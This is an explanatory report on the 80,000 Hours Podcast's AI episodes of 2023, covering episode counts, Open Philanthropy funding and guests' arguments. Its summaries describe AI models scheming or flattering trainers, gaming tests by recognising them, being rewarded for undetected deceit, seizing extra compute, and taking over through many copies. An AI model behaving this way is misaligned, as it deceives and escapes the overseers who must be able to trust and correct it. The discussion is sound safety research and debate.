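# The 80,000 Hours Podcast's coverage of AI in 2023

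## The podcast and how far it turned to AI in 2023

The 80,000 Hours Podcast is a long-form interview show about large global problems and what people can do about them. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, has run it since 2017. The nonprofit is named after the rough number of working hours in a career, and its staff try to steer those hours towards the problems they judge most pressing. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. It also runs a website, a job board and a one-on-one advising service.

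Rob Wiblin, the usual host, trained as an economist and worked for Australian government agencies before joining 80,000 Hours in 2015. Luisa Rodriguez, the second host, previously held research jobs in and around effective altruism, including work on *What We Owe the Future*, a 2022 book by the philosopher William MacAskill. Keiran Harris produced and edited the show in 2023. Most episodes are a conversation with one guest. They often run three hours or more, and the team publishes full transcripts.

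80,000 Hours used to describe the show as conversations about "the world's most pressing problems". It now describes the show as "the most important conversations about artificial intelligence you won't hear anywhere else". By July 2026, it had filed 90 of the show's 277 episodes under AI. The change began in earnest in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI filled most of the schedule from May to the start of September that year, then fell back to about a fifth of it.

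### AI on the show before 2023

In September 2023, 80,000 Hours (2023) put ten of its AI episodes into a compilation. Three were from that year. The other seven dated back as far as 2018, according to the original release months listed by Chartable (2023), a podcast directory.

The oldest episode the team picked is a nearly four-hour interview from October 2018 with Paul Christiano, who was then at OpenAI. He worked on alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Christiano expected AI to change the world gradually, and he explained a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other in front of a person. The hope is that the person can then judge a question too complex to settle unaided. It was an open question whether the honest side would win such a debate, and the show acknowledged this in its notes. The team also picked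 2021 interviews with Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem*, and Chris Olah, a researcher known for studying what goes on inside neural networks.

They also included a critic, Ben Garfinkel, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In July 2020 he had argued that the classic arguments for an AI catastrophe relied on vague notions such as "optimisation power" and on toy thought experiments. Many of them also assumed that a single system would suddenly leap ahead in ability, which he saw no clear reason to expect. He pointed out that machine-learning systems already learn many behaviours that nobody can specify precisely, such as recognising faces or flying helicopters, so it was not obvious why they couldn't learn human preferences too. He still wanted the field of AI safety to grow, but he thought the arguments had received too little scrutiny given the money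 and careers that people had staked on them.

So a loyal listener knew the subject well by 2022, though it was one of many. 80,000 Hours released 24 numbered interviews that year, #120 to #143, and three were mainly about AI. Nova DasSarma discussed information security at AI companies in June, the physicist Max Tegmark discussed AI and news-selection algorithms on 1 July, and Richard Ngo was interviewed in December. The war in Ukraine got two interviews, both with the same guest. The small number of AI interviews did not reflect how important the staff thought AI was. In August they released an unnumbered reading of the organisation's new article on preventing an AI-related catastrophe. In a post that autumn, collected with 80,000 Hours' *2022 in review* (2023), they repeated their view that preventing such a catastrophe might be the most pressing problem in the world.

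### From Ngo to Davidson

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Ngo interview came out on 13 December. Ngo worked at OpenAI, where his job was to anticipate advances in AI and plan how to keep more powerful models from misbehaving.

Much of the episode was about whether large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, understand what they write. Ngo distinguished two meanings of "understand". One is having a subjective experience, which nobody can currently test for. The other is being able to use an idea to reason and draw inferences in unfamiliar situations, which researchers can observe and test. Ngo thought language models already had a good deal of this second kind of understanding, and that they were building representations of the world and drawing sensible conclusions from them. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of the evidence, these abilities had kept improving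 as models got more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and more training data. Wiblin also asked him whether speeding up AI development could be bad, and about "situational awareness", a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in.

The show then went three months without a new AI interview, though it reran Garfinkel's in January. On 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, it published Rodriguez's conversation with the philosopher Robert Long about why current language models were probably not conscious. The next three episodes were about unreliable social science, climate philanthropy and perfectionism.

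80,000 Hours released the next one, Rodriguez's interview with Tom Davidson about how quickly AI might transform the world, on 5 May. In the introduction, Wiblin said there had "unfortunately" been only two AI episodes in six months (he must have meant those with Ngo and Long), but that this was "about to change." He blamed the long gap between having an idea for an episode and releasing it, during which the team had to find the right guest, record the conversation and edit it.

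He then gave his own opinion, which he rarely did on the show. He thought there was a greater than 10% chance that he and his listeners would either die because of actions taken by AI systems or live to see humanity unintentionally lose control of its future. If that was right, he thought, AI was the most important issue of the time, and people should care about it as much for their own sake as for anyone else's. He doubted that children born in 2023 would find paying jobs, or if they did, that their own children would. He said this as an economist who knew that factory automation had not caused lasting unemployment. He was hopeful because so many different kinds of people were becoming aware of the risks.

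Wiblin offered the 10% figure as a personal judgement and did not derive it from anything. It covers two outcomes, one of which leaves everybody alive, and its only time limit is the lifetime of the people listening. He added that surveys suggested experts and the public were converging on something similar, but he named no survey. The figure is weak evidence about the future, but it is quite informative about the show, because Wiblin chose many of the guests and questions and had now told the audience where he stood.

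His explanation of the delay fits the dates. Plans that the team made in the weeks after ChatGPT would have reached listeners in spring, when the AI episodes started arriving. But the show did not always take that long. OpenAI announced its Superalignment project, an effort to work out how to control superintelligent AI, in July 2023, and an interview with its co-lead Jan Leike was out by 7 August. In November, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned to the job. Wiblin invited Nathan Labenz, who had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, and they spoke on 27 November, according to 80,000 Hours. Labenz had so much to say that the team split the recording into two episodes, the first of which was out before the end of December. The show could therefore produce an interview in about a month when the news seemed important enough, though it had not done so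 in the winter after ChatGPT.

### The count for 2023

Going by the dates in the podcast's feed, 80,000 Hours released 33 numbered interviews in 2023, #144 to #176. Fourteen of them were core AI episodes, meaning that AI was their main subject.

| No. | Date | Guest | Affiliation at the time | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 146 | 14 March | Robert Long | Philosopher | Rodriguez |
| 150 | 5 May | Tom Davidson | Open Philanthropy | Rodriguez |
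| 151 | 12 May | Ajeya Cotra | Open Philanthropy | Wiblin |
| 154 | 9 June | Rohin Shah | Google DeepMind | Wiblin |
| 155 | 22 June | Lennart Heim | Centre for the Governance of AI | Wiblin |
| 156 | 10 July | Markus Anderljung | Centre for the Governance of AI | Rodriguez |
| 157 | 24 July | Ezra Klein | *The New York Times* | Wiblin |
| 158 | 31 July | Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy | Wiblin |
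| 159 | 7 August | Jan Leike | OpenAI | Wiblin |
| 161 | 23 August | Michael Webb | Economist | Rodriguez |
| 162 | 1 September | Mustafa Suleyman | Inflection AI | Wiblin |
| 166 | 12 October | Tantum Collins | Formerly the White House and DeepMind | Wiblin |
| 173 | 22 November | Jeff Sebo | New York University | Rodriguez |
| 176 | December | Nathan Labenz | Entrepreneur and podcast host | Wiblin |

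Fourteen of the 33 interviews in 2023, or 42%, were about AI, more than three times the share in 2022. Before May, one of six interviews was about AI. In the 17 weeks from the Davidson interview to the Suleyman interview, ten of 13 were, including all six numbered interviews released from 9 June to 7 August. After that, three of 14 were. The autumn share, 21%, is still higher than the 2022 share, though one episode more or less would change it by seven percentage points.

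Two interviews are hard to classify as AI episodes or not. Joe Carlsmith (#152, 19 May) was an analyst at Open Philanthropy, but his episode is about how to act when the basic questions of philosophy remain unresolved, so it is the weaker candidate. Ian Morris (#168, 23 October) is a historian, but his episode, according to its title, is about whether deep history suggests that "we're heading for an intelligence explosion" (a runaway growth in machine intelligence). The hosts seem to consider it an AI episode, because Wiblin and Rodriguez (2025) put a clip of Morris beside clips of Cotra and Karnofsky in *AGI disagreements and misconceptions*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at least as well as people.) The total is 15 with Morris and 16 with both.

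A stricter count would exclude the episodes with Long and Sebo, who discussed whether AI systems might have minds that matter morally, a separate concern from AI harming people. That leaves 12 AI episodes for the year, which are even more concentrated in the summer, with none before May and two after 1 September.

80000_Hours and Bowerman (2023), in *80,000 Hours spin out announcement and fundraising*, told potential donors that the show had released 14 AI episodes by 9 November. That is two more than the 12 core episodes out by then, since the Sebo and Labenz episodes came later. Adding the Carlsmith and Morris episodes gives exactly 14, which may well be how the staff reached their figure. The match could also be a coincidence, because the post picked out some favourites without listing the rest, and the staff might have counted an unnumbered release. They also had some reason to count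 generously, since the figure appeared in a passage for donors who wanted to know whether 80,000 Hours was a good bet for AI safety.

Sources differ on the total for the year. 80,000 Hours' *2023 Mega-highlights Extravaganza* (2023), released on 31 December, offered one clip per episode, 32 in all. That is one fewer than the number of numbered episodes. The missing one is probably Labenz, because the team did not release highlights from that interview until 15 January. 80,000 Hours' *2023 in review* (2024) gives "around 35 podcast episodes", which may include a few unnumbered releases, such as an audio version of the career guide and a reading of an article on war between great powers. A 2025 review by 80,000 Hours of its own work lists 31 interviews on the main feed for 2023. It also lists 33 for 2022, a year with 24 numbered episodes, so it used a different counting rule. The staff warned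 in that review that the figures were best guesses and that their tracking had changed. This report uses the episode numbers because they are the only series that anyone can check one by one.

### The guests and the funder

Three of the 14 core guests worked at AI companies. Shah was at Google DeepMind, Leike was at OpenAI, and Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, was running Inflection AI, a newer company. Another three came from policy: Heim and Anderljung did research at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Collins had worked on AI policy at the White House and DeepMind. Davidson, Cotra and Karnofsky worked for Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Long and Sebo are philosophers. The other three were a journalist (Klein), an economist (Webb) and an entrepreneur (Labenz). Counting Morris as a core guest would add a historian.

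Most of these people worked on AI for a living, and most already took its risks seriously. The closest successor to Garfinkel's sceptical interview was the one with Shah, who had spent years listening both to people who expect disaster and to people who think the fear is overblown. 80,000 Hours said he had ended up somewhere in the middle. The two guests with the biggest public profiles had the shortest episodes. Suleyman's is an hour long and Klein's an hour and 19 minutes, while the first 13 core episodes average about two and three-quarter hours.

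Open Philanthropy employed three of the 14 core guests (four of 16 with Carlsmith) and was also by far the largest funder of the people interviewing them. In the fundraising post, 80000_Hours and Bowerman asked the public for $1.2 million, the last 20% of the general budget for the nine months from October 2023 to June 2024. Open Philanthropy had already supplied the other 80%. It was also paying for the organisation's marketing, which was not part of the general budget.

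At the start of the Davidson episode, Wiblin and Rodriguez both name Open Philanthropy as Davidson's employer, but neither mentions that it funded 80,000 Hours. Wiblin doesn't mention it in his closing remarks either. The published description of the Cotra interview also gives her job title and employer but leaves out the funding. 80,000 Hours did disclose the relationship on a public page about its donors, and it included the 80% figure in the fundraising post. But someone who found the show through a podcast app in May 2023 would not have learned of the funding from the introduction.

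A commenter on the fundraising post suspected that Open Philanthropy was propping up 80,000 Hours to serve its own aims. Niel Bowerman, then one of the organisation's leaders and later its chief executive, answered that 80,000 Hours had been interested in longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, for several years before its first Open Philanthropy grant. That is a fair reply to the charge that the money changed the organisation's priorities, but it is less relevant to who gets invited for a three-hour interview. The innocent explanation for the choice of guests is that Open Philanthropy paid people to think full time about when advanced AI would arrive and what might go wrong, and few other employers did. The field was also small, and Davidson told Rodriguez that the podcast had helped persuade him to leave school teaching for work on AI. None of this suggests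 that anyone changed an interview to please a funder, but the podcast could easily have included a sentence of disclosure at the start of each episode.

### What stayed on the schedule

The other 19 interviews of 2023 resemble those of earlier years. Four were on global health and poverty: Elie Hassenfeld on the charity evaluator GiveWell, Paul Niehaus on cash transfers, Santosh Harish on air pollution and Lucia Coulter on lead poisoning. Johannes Ackva and Hannah Ritchie covered climate and the environment. In the autumn, Kevin Esvelt and Alison Young talked about engineered pandemics and laboratory accidents. Only one numbered interview was about animals, with Seren Kell on alternatives to meat, although in April the main feed also carried a conversation about shrimp welfare from 80k After Hours, the organisation's second show.

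Apart from the episodes with Carlsmith and Morris, the others covered subjects ranging from cancer and the abolition of slavery to brain-reading devices and the case for ignoring the news. Even at the height of the summer, the team released interviews with Hassenfeld and Ritchie on other subjects. The next AI interview after Suleyman's came almost six weeks later. Between Collins's episode in October and Sebo's in late November, the show released six episodes, and only the one with Morris came close to the subject of AI.

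## What guests said about fast AI progress and loss of human control

Most of the worry in these interviews depends on how fast AI advances. Holden Karnofsky told Wiblin that if people could adapt to AI as it arrived, he would be tempted to work on other problems. Tom Davidson had tried to estimate how much time people might have.

### How fast takeoff might be

Davidson had just drafted a report on AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to doing all of it and more. He measured it from when AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could do 100%. A cognitive task is anything a person could do remotely, such as planning a house move, but not carrying the boxes. He weighted each task by what the world paid people to do it in 2020. If drivers earned $2 trillion, about 2% of world output, automating all driving would count as 2%. He used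 2020 pay throughout because automating a task makes it cheaper, which shrinks its share of the economy.

In Davidson's main scenario, AI makes AI researchers about five times as productive within 10 to 15 years, possibly sooner. That speeds up AI research, and before long AI can do everything the staff of OpenAI and DeepMind do on a computer. From there, he thought a 1,000-fold improvement in capabilities within a year was a fairly conservative default, unless people deliberately tried to slow down. He gave no unit for "capabilities", so this is the hardest of his figures to check.

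Much of the speed comes from running many copies of a model. Training a model takes far more compute (computing power) than running it, so the chips that trained it can run a great many copies as soon as training ends. Davidson guessed that GPT-4's training chips could run perhaps a million copies of GPT-4, though he hadn't worked it out and thought the number might be lower. His round figures for a training run give a similar number. If a model predicts the next word 10 trillion times during 100 days of training, or 8.6 million seconds, the chips process more than a million words a second. If one copy writes a word a second, which is slower than most people talk, those chips can run over a million copies.

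Davidson guessed that a later system, able to replace all the human workers at an AI company, could run as 100 million copies. The number grows because developers who train a language model with 100 times the compute make it about ten times as large and give it ten times as much data. Each copy then needs ten times as much computing power to run, but 100 times as much is available, so the number of copies goes up tenfold. Two such steps turn a million copies into 100 million. Davidson expected the copies to find ways to run on less computing power, and soon to number in the billions.

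To turn this into a forecast, he estimated how much more "effective compute" developers would need for AI that can do every cognitive task than for AI that can do a fifth of them. (Effective compute counts a better algorithm as if it were extra computing power.) His best guess was 3,000 times as much, but he thought anything from ten times to a million times was possible. One reason to expect a small gap is that a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a person's, so a modest increase in size might bring a large jump in ability. But the gap could be large because human work is so varied. Language models learn from text, for example, and nobody has written down much of what factory workers know.

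Davidson thought effective compute was growing about tenfold a year, and that AI's help with chips and algorithms might raise this to thirtyfold. At those rates, crossing a 3,000-fold gap takes roughly two to four years. His median for the whole takeoff was three years. He saw a 20% or 25% chance that it would take less than a year, and about a 20% chance that it would take more than ten.

The tenfold annual rate looks a little high. Spending on the largest training runs was tripling every year, the price of compute was halving every two and a half years, and the compute needed for a given result was halving about every 15 months. Together, those trends give roughly sevenfold growth a year. A note from Davidson that 80,000 Hours added to the transcript put recent growth for language models at about sixfold. At that rate, crossing the same gap would take four and a half years without any help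 from AI. The difference is real but small compared with the uncertainty about the size of the gap.

He estimated the danger less formally. About a year before the interview, he had spent a morning working out the probability of an AI takeover, in which AI systems rather than people decide what happens in the future, and arrived at a little over 10% by 2070. By the time he spoke to Rodriguez, he thought he would say about 20%, because powerful AI now seemed more likely and closer, which left less time to prepare.

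Rodriguez told Davidson she found much of this hard to believe. He himself raised the objection that science needs experiments as well as ideas, and she gave the example of a five-year drug trial. He thought AI scientists would plan each experiment much more carefully and keep laboratories running all night, but he agreed that trials on people would be especially hard to speed up. She then asked whether new ideas were getting harder to find. He agreed, noting that the number of scientists had grown by 4% or 5% a year for 80 years while technological progress had, if anything, slowed. But he said AI scientists could build more AI scientists, and in the economic models he had looked at, this growth in the workforce outweighed the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

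Rodriguez said GPT-4 sometimes got confused and said silly things, but she couldn't see how this would lead to AI systems that wanted to disempower humanity. Davidson answered with an imaginary AI that solves maths problems. Its developers reward it for accurate answers and give it more and more freedom because that improves the answers. One day it breaks into another computing cluster to get more computing power, nobody notices, and it gets its reward. It may end up caring only about accurate answers, even though it knows people would object to its methods. Davidson added after the interview that he didn't think this particular story was likely. But it shows that he was worried about a system that understands people and doesn't care, which is a different problem from GPT-4 misunderstanding people because it wasn't capable enough.

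The historian Ian Morris agreed with Davidson about speed, but started his argument much further back in history. He argued that change has accelerated with each great shift in how people live, from foraging to farming to fossil fuels, and that the technologies now on the way will alter what a human being is. In their compilation, Wiblin and Rodriguez titled his segment "why we won't end up living like The Jetsons", after the cartoon family who have flying cars but otherwise live much like Americans of the 1960s. Davidson had used a shorter version of the same argument. Two past accelerations are a small sample, and they don't show which technology will bring the next one or when. Three more years of evidence can't do much to confirm or refute a claim on that scale, but it still has supporters. Ajeya Cotra, returning to the show after joining METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can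 do on their own, told Wiblin there was "a pretty good chance" that 2050 would look as different from today as today does from the time of hunter-gatherers.

### Saints, sycophants and schemers

In her 2023 interview, Cotra had been more concerned with how anyone would know what goals a trained model had. She compared humanity to an eight-year-old orphan who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. All kinds of people apply because so much money is at stake, and he has no adult he can trust, so he must rely on interviews and work trials he designs himself.

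Cotra sorted the applicants who do well into three types. Saints do well because they really care about the child's interests. Sycophants want the child's praise and will deceive him to get it. Schemers want something else and behave well until they have the job. Cotra noted that few people are pure sycophants, but thought training might produce AI models that were. All three types can behave the same way in training.

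In training on human feedback, a person, or a second model trained to imitate that person's judgements, scores what the model does, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Three models that give the same answers get the same scores whatever their motives, so people can't use the scores to tell them apart. A model with situational awareness, which Wiblin had also discussed with Ngo, could pass a safety test by recognising that it is a test.

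She thought the real situation was worse than a tie, because trainers would sometimes reward dishonesty by accident. Suppose a model writes code that works only on the tests its trainers use, and also alters some financial records to show a bigger profit. If the trainers notice only the problem with the code, they will penalise that and reward the false profit. The model may learn not to deceive people, or it may learn which kinds of deceit they catch.

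Wiblin thought there was "something perverse" about the idea that punishing deception could produce a better deceiver, since reinforcement usually moves a system towards what the trainer wants. Cotra replied that reinforcement would work as normal and the trainers would see less cheating, but they couldn't tell whether the model had become more honest or was waiting for a better chance to cheat. Wiblin also suggested that an honest model ought to be simpler, since it doesn't need to work out when it can get away with lying. Cotra didn't think this was obvious, because many more goals would make a model a schemer than a saint, and training might reach one of the schemer's goals more easily.

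Cotra acknowledged that several of these steps were open questions. She wanted experiments in which a model starts out less capable than its supervisor and later becomes more capable in some respect. Researchers could vary how often the supervisor makes a mistake, from never to once in 10,000 judgements to once in 100, and see whether the model stays honest after overtaking the supervisor. Some people she knew expected one mistake in 10,000 to be enough for training to favour a deceptive model. Others thought training was more like raising a child, who may occasionally get away with stealing sweets and still grow up honest. Nobody had done much to test this. Existing tests, including those that METR's predecessor ran on GPT-4, measured whether a model could do something dangerous, not whether it would try to.

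Cotra was worried about AI systems that understood people very well. Like Garfinkel, she saw no special reason why AI should fail to learn human preferences, and she didn't expect a household robot to misunderstand what people like for dinner and cook the family cat.

Cotra was a little more hopeful than before, partly because the public seemed to want slower AI progress and partly because she had thought of more things to try. One was to reward a model for proposing plans that people understand, have another copy look for flaws, and have a separate model carry the plans out. This makes cheating harder, but it also rules out good plans that an AI can't explain. For example, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, made excellent moves that experts couldn't explain. Cotra feared that companies would abandon the safer method once it put them at a disadvantage.

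Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind hadn't found a compelling argument that AI built with machine learning would be dangerous by default, or that it would be safe by default. He and Cotra disagreed less than this suggests, because she was describing a way that training could go wrong and was unsure about two of the steps that would make it likely. His view is harder to reconcile with Davidson's 20%, although a person can give odds without having a proof. Shah's position was the easiest to defend on the evidence available in 2023, but it was a poor reason to relax because it left the safety of a very powerful technology unknown.

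Some of the missing evidence has since arrived. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, discussed an attempt to train models not to scheme against their users and developers. According to 80,000 Hours, the training substantially reduced scheming but didn't eliminate it. The researchers also found that models were increasingly aware of being tested, and tended to scheme less when they thought they were. This is very close to the problem Cotra described, since some of the improvement might be honesty and some might be better behavior only during tests. Shah could fairly reply that a model that sometimes schemes in a test is still a long way from one that is dangerous by default. But researchers can now measure the possibility that Cotra had to explain with an analogy about an orphan and a fortune.

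### Takeover by force of numbers

Karnofsky thought people could lose control to AI even without "superintelligence" (Wiblin and Harris, 2023, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*). Many people stop listening when they hear that word, because they doubt that being cleverer than everyone else would be enough to conquer the world. In his scenario, AI never gets more capable than the most capable people, but developers can still copy it. The copies can find ways to run more copies on the same hardware, and the world might end up with tens or hundreds of billions of them. If they had different values from people and worked together, people might no longer be in control.

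Wiblin regretted that he and others had said so little about this route. It relies on the same arithmetic as Davidson's million copies of GPT-4, but it also requires the AIs to share a goal that people don't have and to cooperate on it. It therefore makes the threat easier to picture but doesn't show that Cotra's schemers are likely.

Karnofsky also disagreed with people who thought that alignment was the whole problem, though misalignment remained the risk he worried about most. He thought it was unclear whether a takeover would kill everyone, because an expanding AI civilisation might lose very little by leaving people alone on one planet. He would still be frightened of AIs that did exactly what people told them, since the first people to control them might be ruthless.

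Karnofsky's playbook had four parts. The first was alignment research, and he thought AI might end up doing much of it. A huge number of human-level systems could perhaps do thousands of years' worth of research in a few months. Karnofsky said there was a lot to hate about this idea, and Wiblin summed it up as asking agents we don't trust to make themselves trustworthy. But Karnofsky thought it could work, provided the systems weren't yet able or inclined to sabotage it.

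The second part was standards and monitoring: testing whether a system is dangerous and agreeing in advance what its developer must do if it is. The third was a successful and careful AI company, which could pay for safety research on the most advanced models, influence how others behaved, and use its first very powerful systems to make later ones safer. It could also do a lot of harm by speeding up the race, and Karnofsky was careful not to recommend starting such a company.

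The fourth was information security. A thief who steals a trained model doesn't have to pay for the training and can remove whatever safety training its developer gave it. Imperfect security would still help, because delaying a theft by even a few months could matter a great deal if AI were improving quickly. Karnofsky was inclined to think that the effective altruism movement had neglected this. He wasn't sure it would have been better if its members had spent ten years warning about stolen models while only a few people worked on alignment, but he thought a more even balance probably would have been.

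The third part deserves some caution because Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, was the president of Anthropic, which presents itself as a company of this kind. He brought this up himself, and Wiblin disclosed it at the start along with Open Philanthropy's support for 80,000 Hours. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic. In another 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, he said that humanity was handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible, but he still gave roughly even odds that things would go well if it carried on recklessly. He based those odds on judgement rather than a model, and they fit his view in 2023 that people might succeed partly by luck.

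### Four years and a fifth of the compute

Jan Leike was trying to put the first part of that playbook into practice. In July 2023, OpenAI put him and co-founder Ilya Sutskever in charge of a project called Superalignment. The company set a four-year goal for the project and promised it 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured so far. Wiblin thought there was a "frankly bizarre" likelihood that this would be one of the most important things to happen on Earth that decade.

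Leike started from a problem close to Cotra's. OpenAI trained ChatGPT by asking people which of several answers they preferred, which works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. His solution relied on checking work often being easier than doing it. A person may not be able to find every bug in a long program, but can confirm one that an AI assistant points out. Developers could train the assistant on the easier job of checking, then use it to supervise a model doing the harder work. The eventual aim was an automated alignment researcher about as good as the best human ones, which OpenAI could run on a very large scale. Leike did not know how to align something vastly smarter than people, and thought the next generation of models was a much easier place to start.

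The team would also need to check its success with methods it hadn't used in training, because a model might otherwise just learn to pass the tests. This precaution would only partly help against a scheming model, which may recognise a new test as a test. Leike hoped researchers could make more progress by looking inside the model, erasing its memory and comparing what it said in different situations.

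OpenAI had committed 20% of the compute it had secured by mid-2023 to alignment. One listener asked how that compared with the growth in the company's spending on making its models more capable. Leike said this was the wrong comparison, because the commitment was a very large increase on what OpenAI had spent on alignment before, and nobody had forced the company to make it. The listener had a good point, though, because that 20% could become a small share of OpenAI's total compute within a few years.

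Wiblin also asked whether releasing ChatGPT had raised or lowered the risk of extinction. Leike called it a hard question and didn't settle on either answer. He thought it would probably have been better to release ChatGPT a little later. But he also thought the public was going to discover at some point how good language models had become, and he was surprised by how much ChatGPT had advanced the discussion of AI's risks.

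The project lasted ten months. Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and he soon joined Anthropic to do similar work. OpenAI's promise of compute for the team had been voluntary, and nobody could enforce it. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company had never provided the promised compute.

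The idea has been much more successful than the team. By the time Cotra returned to the show, every major AI company planned to use AI to work out how to make AI safe. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, discussed these plans in an interview recorded in June 2026. At the time, he thought full superintelligence could arrive within two or three years. According to Tom Reed, who wrote up the conversation, Irving thinks the plans might work but hasn't seen compelling evidence that they will hold up once AI moves beyond human level, the part of the problem that Leike had put off.

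## What guests said about regulation, AI companies, jobs and AI minds

Leike had to rely on a voluntary promise, but other guests discussed what governments could make AI companies do. Most wanted more outside supervision, but they disagreed about what kind would work and whether any legislature would vote for it.

### Controlling the chips

In Wiblin and Harris's *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (2023), Heim, who trained as a computer engineer, argued that governments should start with hardware when regulating AI.

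Developers need algorithms, data and compute to build a model. Anyone can copy algorithms and data from a hard drive, but chips are physical objects that governments can count, and two people can't use the same chip at full capacity at the same time. Very few companies are involved in making the most advanced chips. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print them, and Heim thought TSMC, in Taiwan, produced about 90% of these chips. He wanted to regulate specialised data-centre chips, which were probably less than 1% of all chips, and not the ones in people's phones or gaming computers.

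If regulators decided that models above a certain size were dangerous, and training one took about 5,000 chips for six months, they could keep a register of everyone with more than 5,000 chips and ask cloud companies, which rent out computing power, who is using that many. Cloud companies already know how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they bill for it. They usually don't know what the chips are being used for, which is why Netflix is happy to rent servers from Amazon, a direct competitor. The records therefore give only an upper limit on what a customer trained, because the same chips could have been used to train one large model or ten small ones, or just to answer users' questions. But a customer who never had enough chips can't have trained a model above the threshold.

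Heim suggested that a developer might need one licence to train a model that large and another to release it. Cloud companies would refuse to run unlicensed models, and police would have a direct line to the companies to get a harmful system switched off quickly.

In October 2022 the United States had already banned exports to China of chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, cut the exchange rate to about 400, kept the calculating speed the same and continued selling to China. Heim thought this made training only 10% or perhaps 30% harder, and wanted restrictions that made it at least ten times harder. The US government dropped the exchange-rate test in October 2023, but by then Chinese companies had bought many of the modified chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 2,048 of them to train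 a model at least as good as the original GPT-4. According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the final training run cost about $5.6 million. Heim was right about the loophole, but a rule that covered only training runs on 5,000 chips or more would not have applied to DeepSeek's.

One possibility was for the chips themselves to enforce the rules. Nvidia had once tried something similar to stop people from using its gaming chips to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The chips recognised the mining program by its unusual pattern of memory use and slowed down. This worked until Nvidia accidentally published software that removed the limit, and people later found other ways around it. Heim expected AI training to be much harder to recognise, because developers keep changing their models and could disguise what they were doing. He was more hopeful about ways for a developer to prove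 what it had trained, though proving that it hadn't trained anything else was still unsolved.

Wiblin didn't believe any of this would be enough. GPT-4 had reportedly cost more than $100 million to develop, and he asked when someone might train the same thing for $100,000. The cost would have to fall a thousandfold, which is about ten halvings. Heim assumed that better algorithms halved the compute needed every year, and that better hardware halved the price of compute every two years. That makes one and a half halvings a year, so ten would take just under seven years, though Heim said seven or eight. The slower trends behind Davidson's forecast give a little over eight years.

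Heim thought it would probably take longer, because chip memory was growing more slowly than chip speed, companies had stopped publishing their best algorithms, and his figure for algorithms came from image recognition, which might not be a good guide to language models. Wiblin replied that with costs falling this fast, each obstacle would add only a year or two. He thought chip controls would work for five or ten years before governments had to watch far more computers or accept that everyone had dangerous models.

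Heim answered that the leading developers would benefit from the same improvements, so their models would still be better than anything an amateur could train and could help defend everyone else. Wiblin found this frightening, because AI systems might end up fighting each other too fast for people to follow. Heim's colleague Markus Anderljung pointed out a gap in the argument in his own interview a few weeks later. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it may not matter much that someone else has a better model.

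### Checking models before release

Anderljung, head of policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, had just published a paper with 25 co-authors on regulating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. He told Rodriguez that governments would have to act before a company released such a model.

One reason was that developers don't know what a new model will be able to do. Language models had been terrible at adding long numbers, then quite suddenly got much better as they grew. People also keep finding new abilities after release. It took them a while to notice that a model solves riddles better if they ask it to reason step by step. Safeguards were also unreliable, and users kept finding ways to talk ChatGPT out of its instructions. And a company can't take a model back once other people have copies. Anderljung was most worried that these problems would combine,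 so that a company releases a model it believes is safe and somebody discovers a dangerous ability after copies have spread widely.

He wanted developers to assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders check the assessment, use the results to decide whether to release it, and reassess the risks as people found new uses for it. A regulator would enforce this, preferably through licences, much as aviation authorities approve a new aircraft. He wanted licences for developers and for releases, and probably for training too. The paper suggested covering models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, more than most systems of the time had used.

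Anderljung acknowledged that the tests were weak. If testers try hard to make a model do something dangerous and fail, that is some evidence that it can't, but they may have asked in the wrong way. A deceptive model could also hide what it can do, the problem Cotra had described. OpenAI had about 50 outsiders test GPT-4 over six months, and Anderljung expected an effort of that size to be "woefully inadequate" for later models. He said that since the financial crisis, regulators have placed staff inside some large banks, where they sit in on certain meetings, and he could imagine something similar at AI companies.

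### What Washington might accept

Ezra Klein, who had spent years reporting on Congress, judged proposals partly by whether anyone there would vote for them. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours, he said that a campaign to slow AI down because it might kill everyone would lose, but that Congress might well refuse to let companies release products that didn't meet a standard. One example he gave was requiring companies to explain how their models reach their answers. Nobody knew how to do this for the leading models, so the rule would have blocked them all. Klein accepted that such explanations might never be possible, but he still liked the idea.

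Klein also wanted the companies that build models to be liable for harm they should have foreseen. A microwave manufacturer doesn't have to pay if someone uses the microwave as a club, but it does if the microwave explodes when a four-year-old hits all the buttons. Klein thought that if existing models had been good enough to really help someone build a biological weapon, releasing them would have been negligent, because the companies knew users could get around the safeguards.

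Klein was more doubtful about the audits at the centre of Anderljung's plan. He didn't think the auditors he had spoken to understood the models well enough, and he feared that a passed audit would reassure people without good reason. Anderljung also knew the tests were weak, but he wanted to require them anyway and improve them over time. Klein also thought licences would be hard to get through Congress, because Google, Meta and Microsoft could afford the lawyers and members wouldn't want to protect those companies from smaller competitors.

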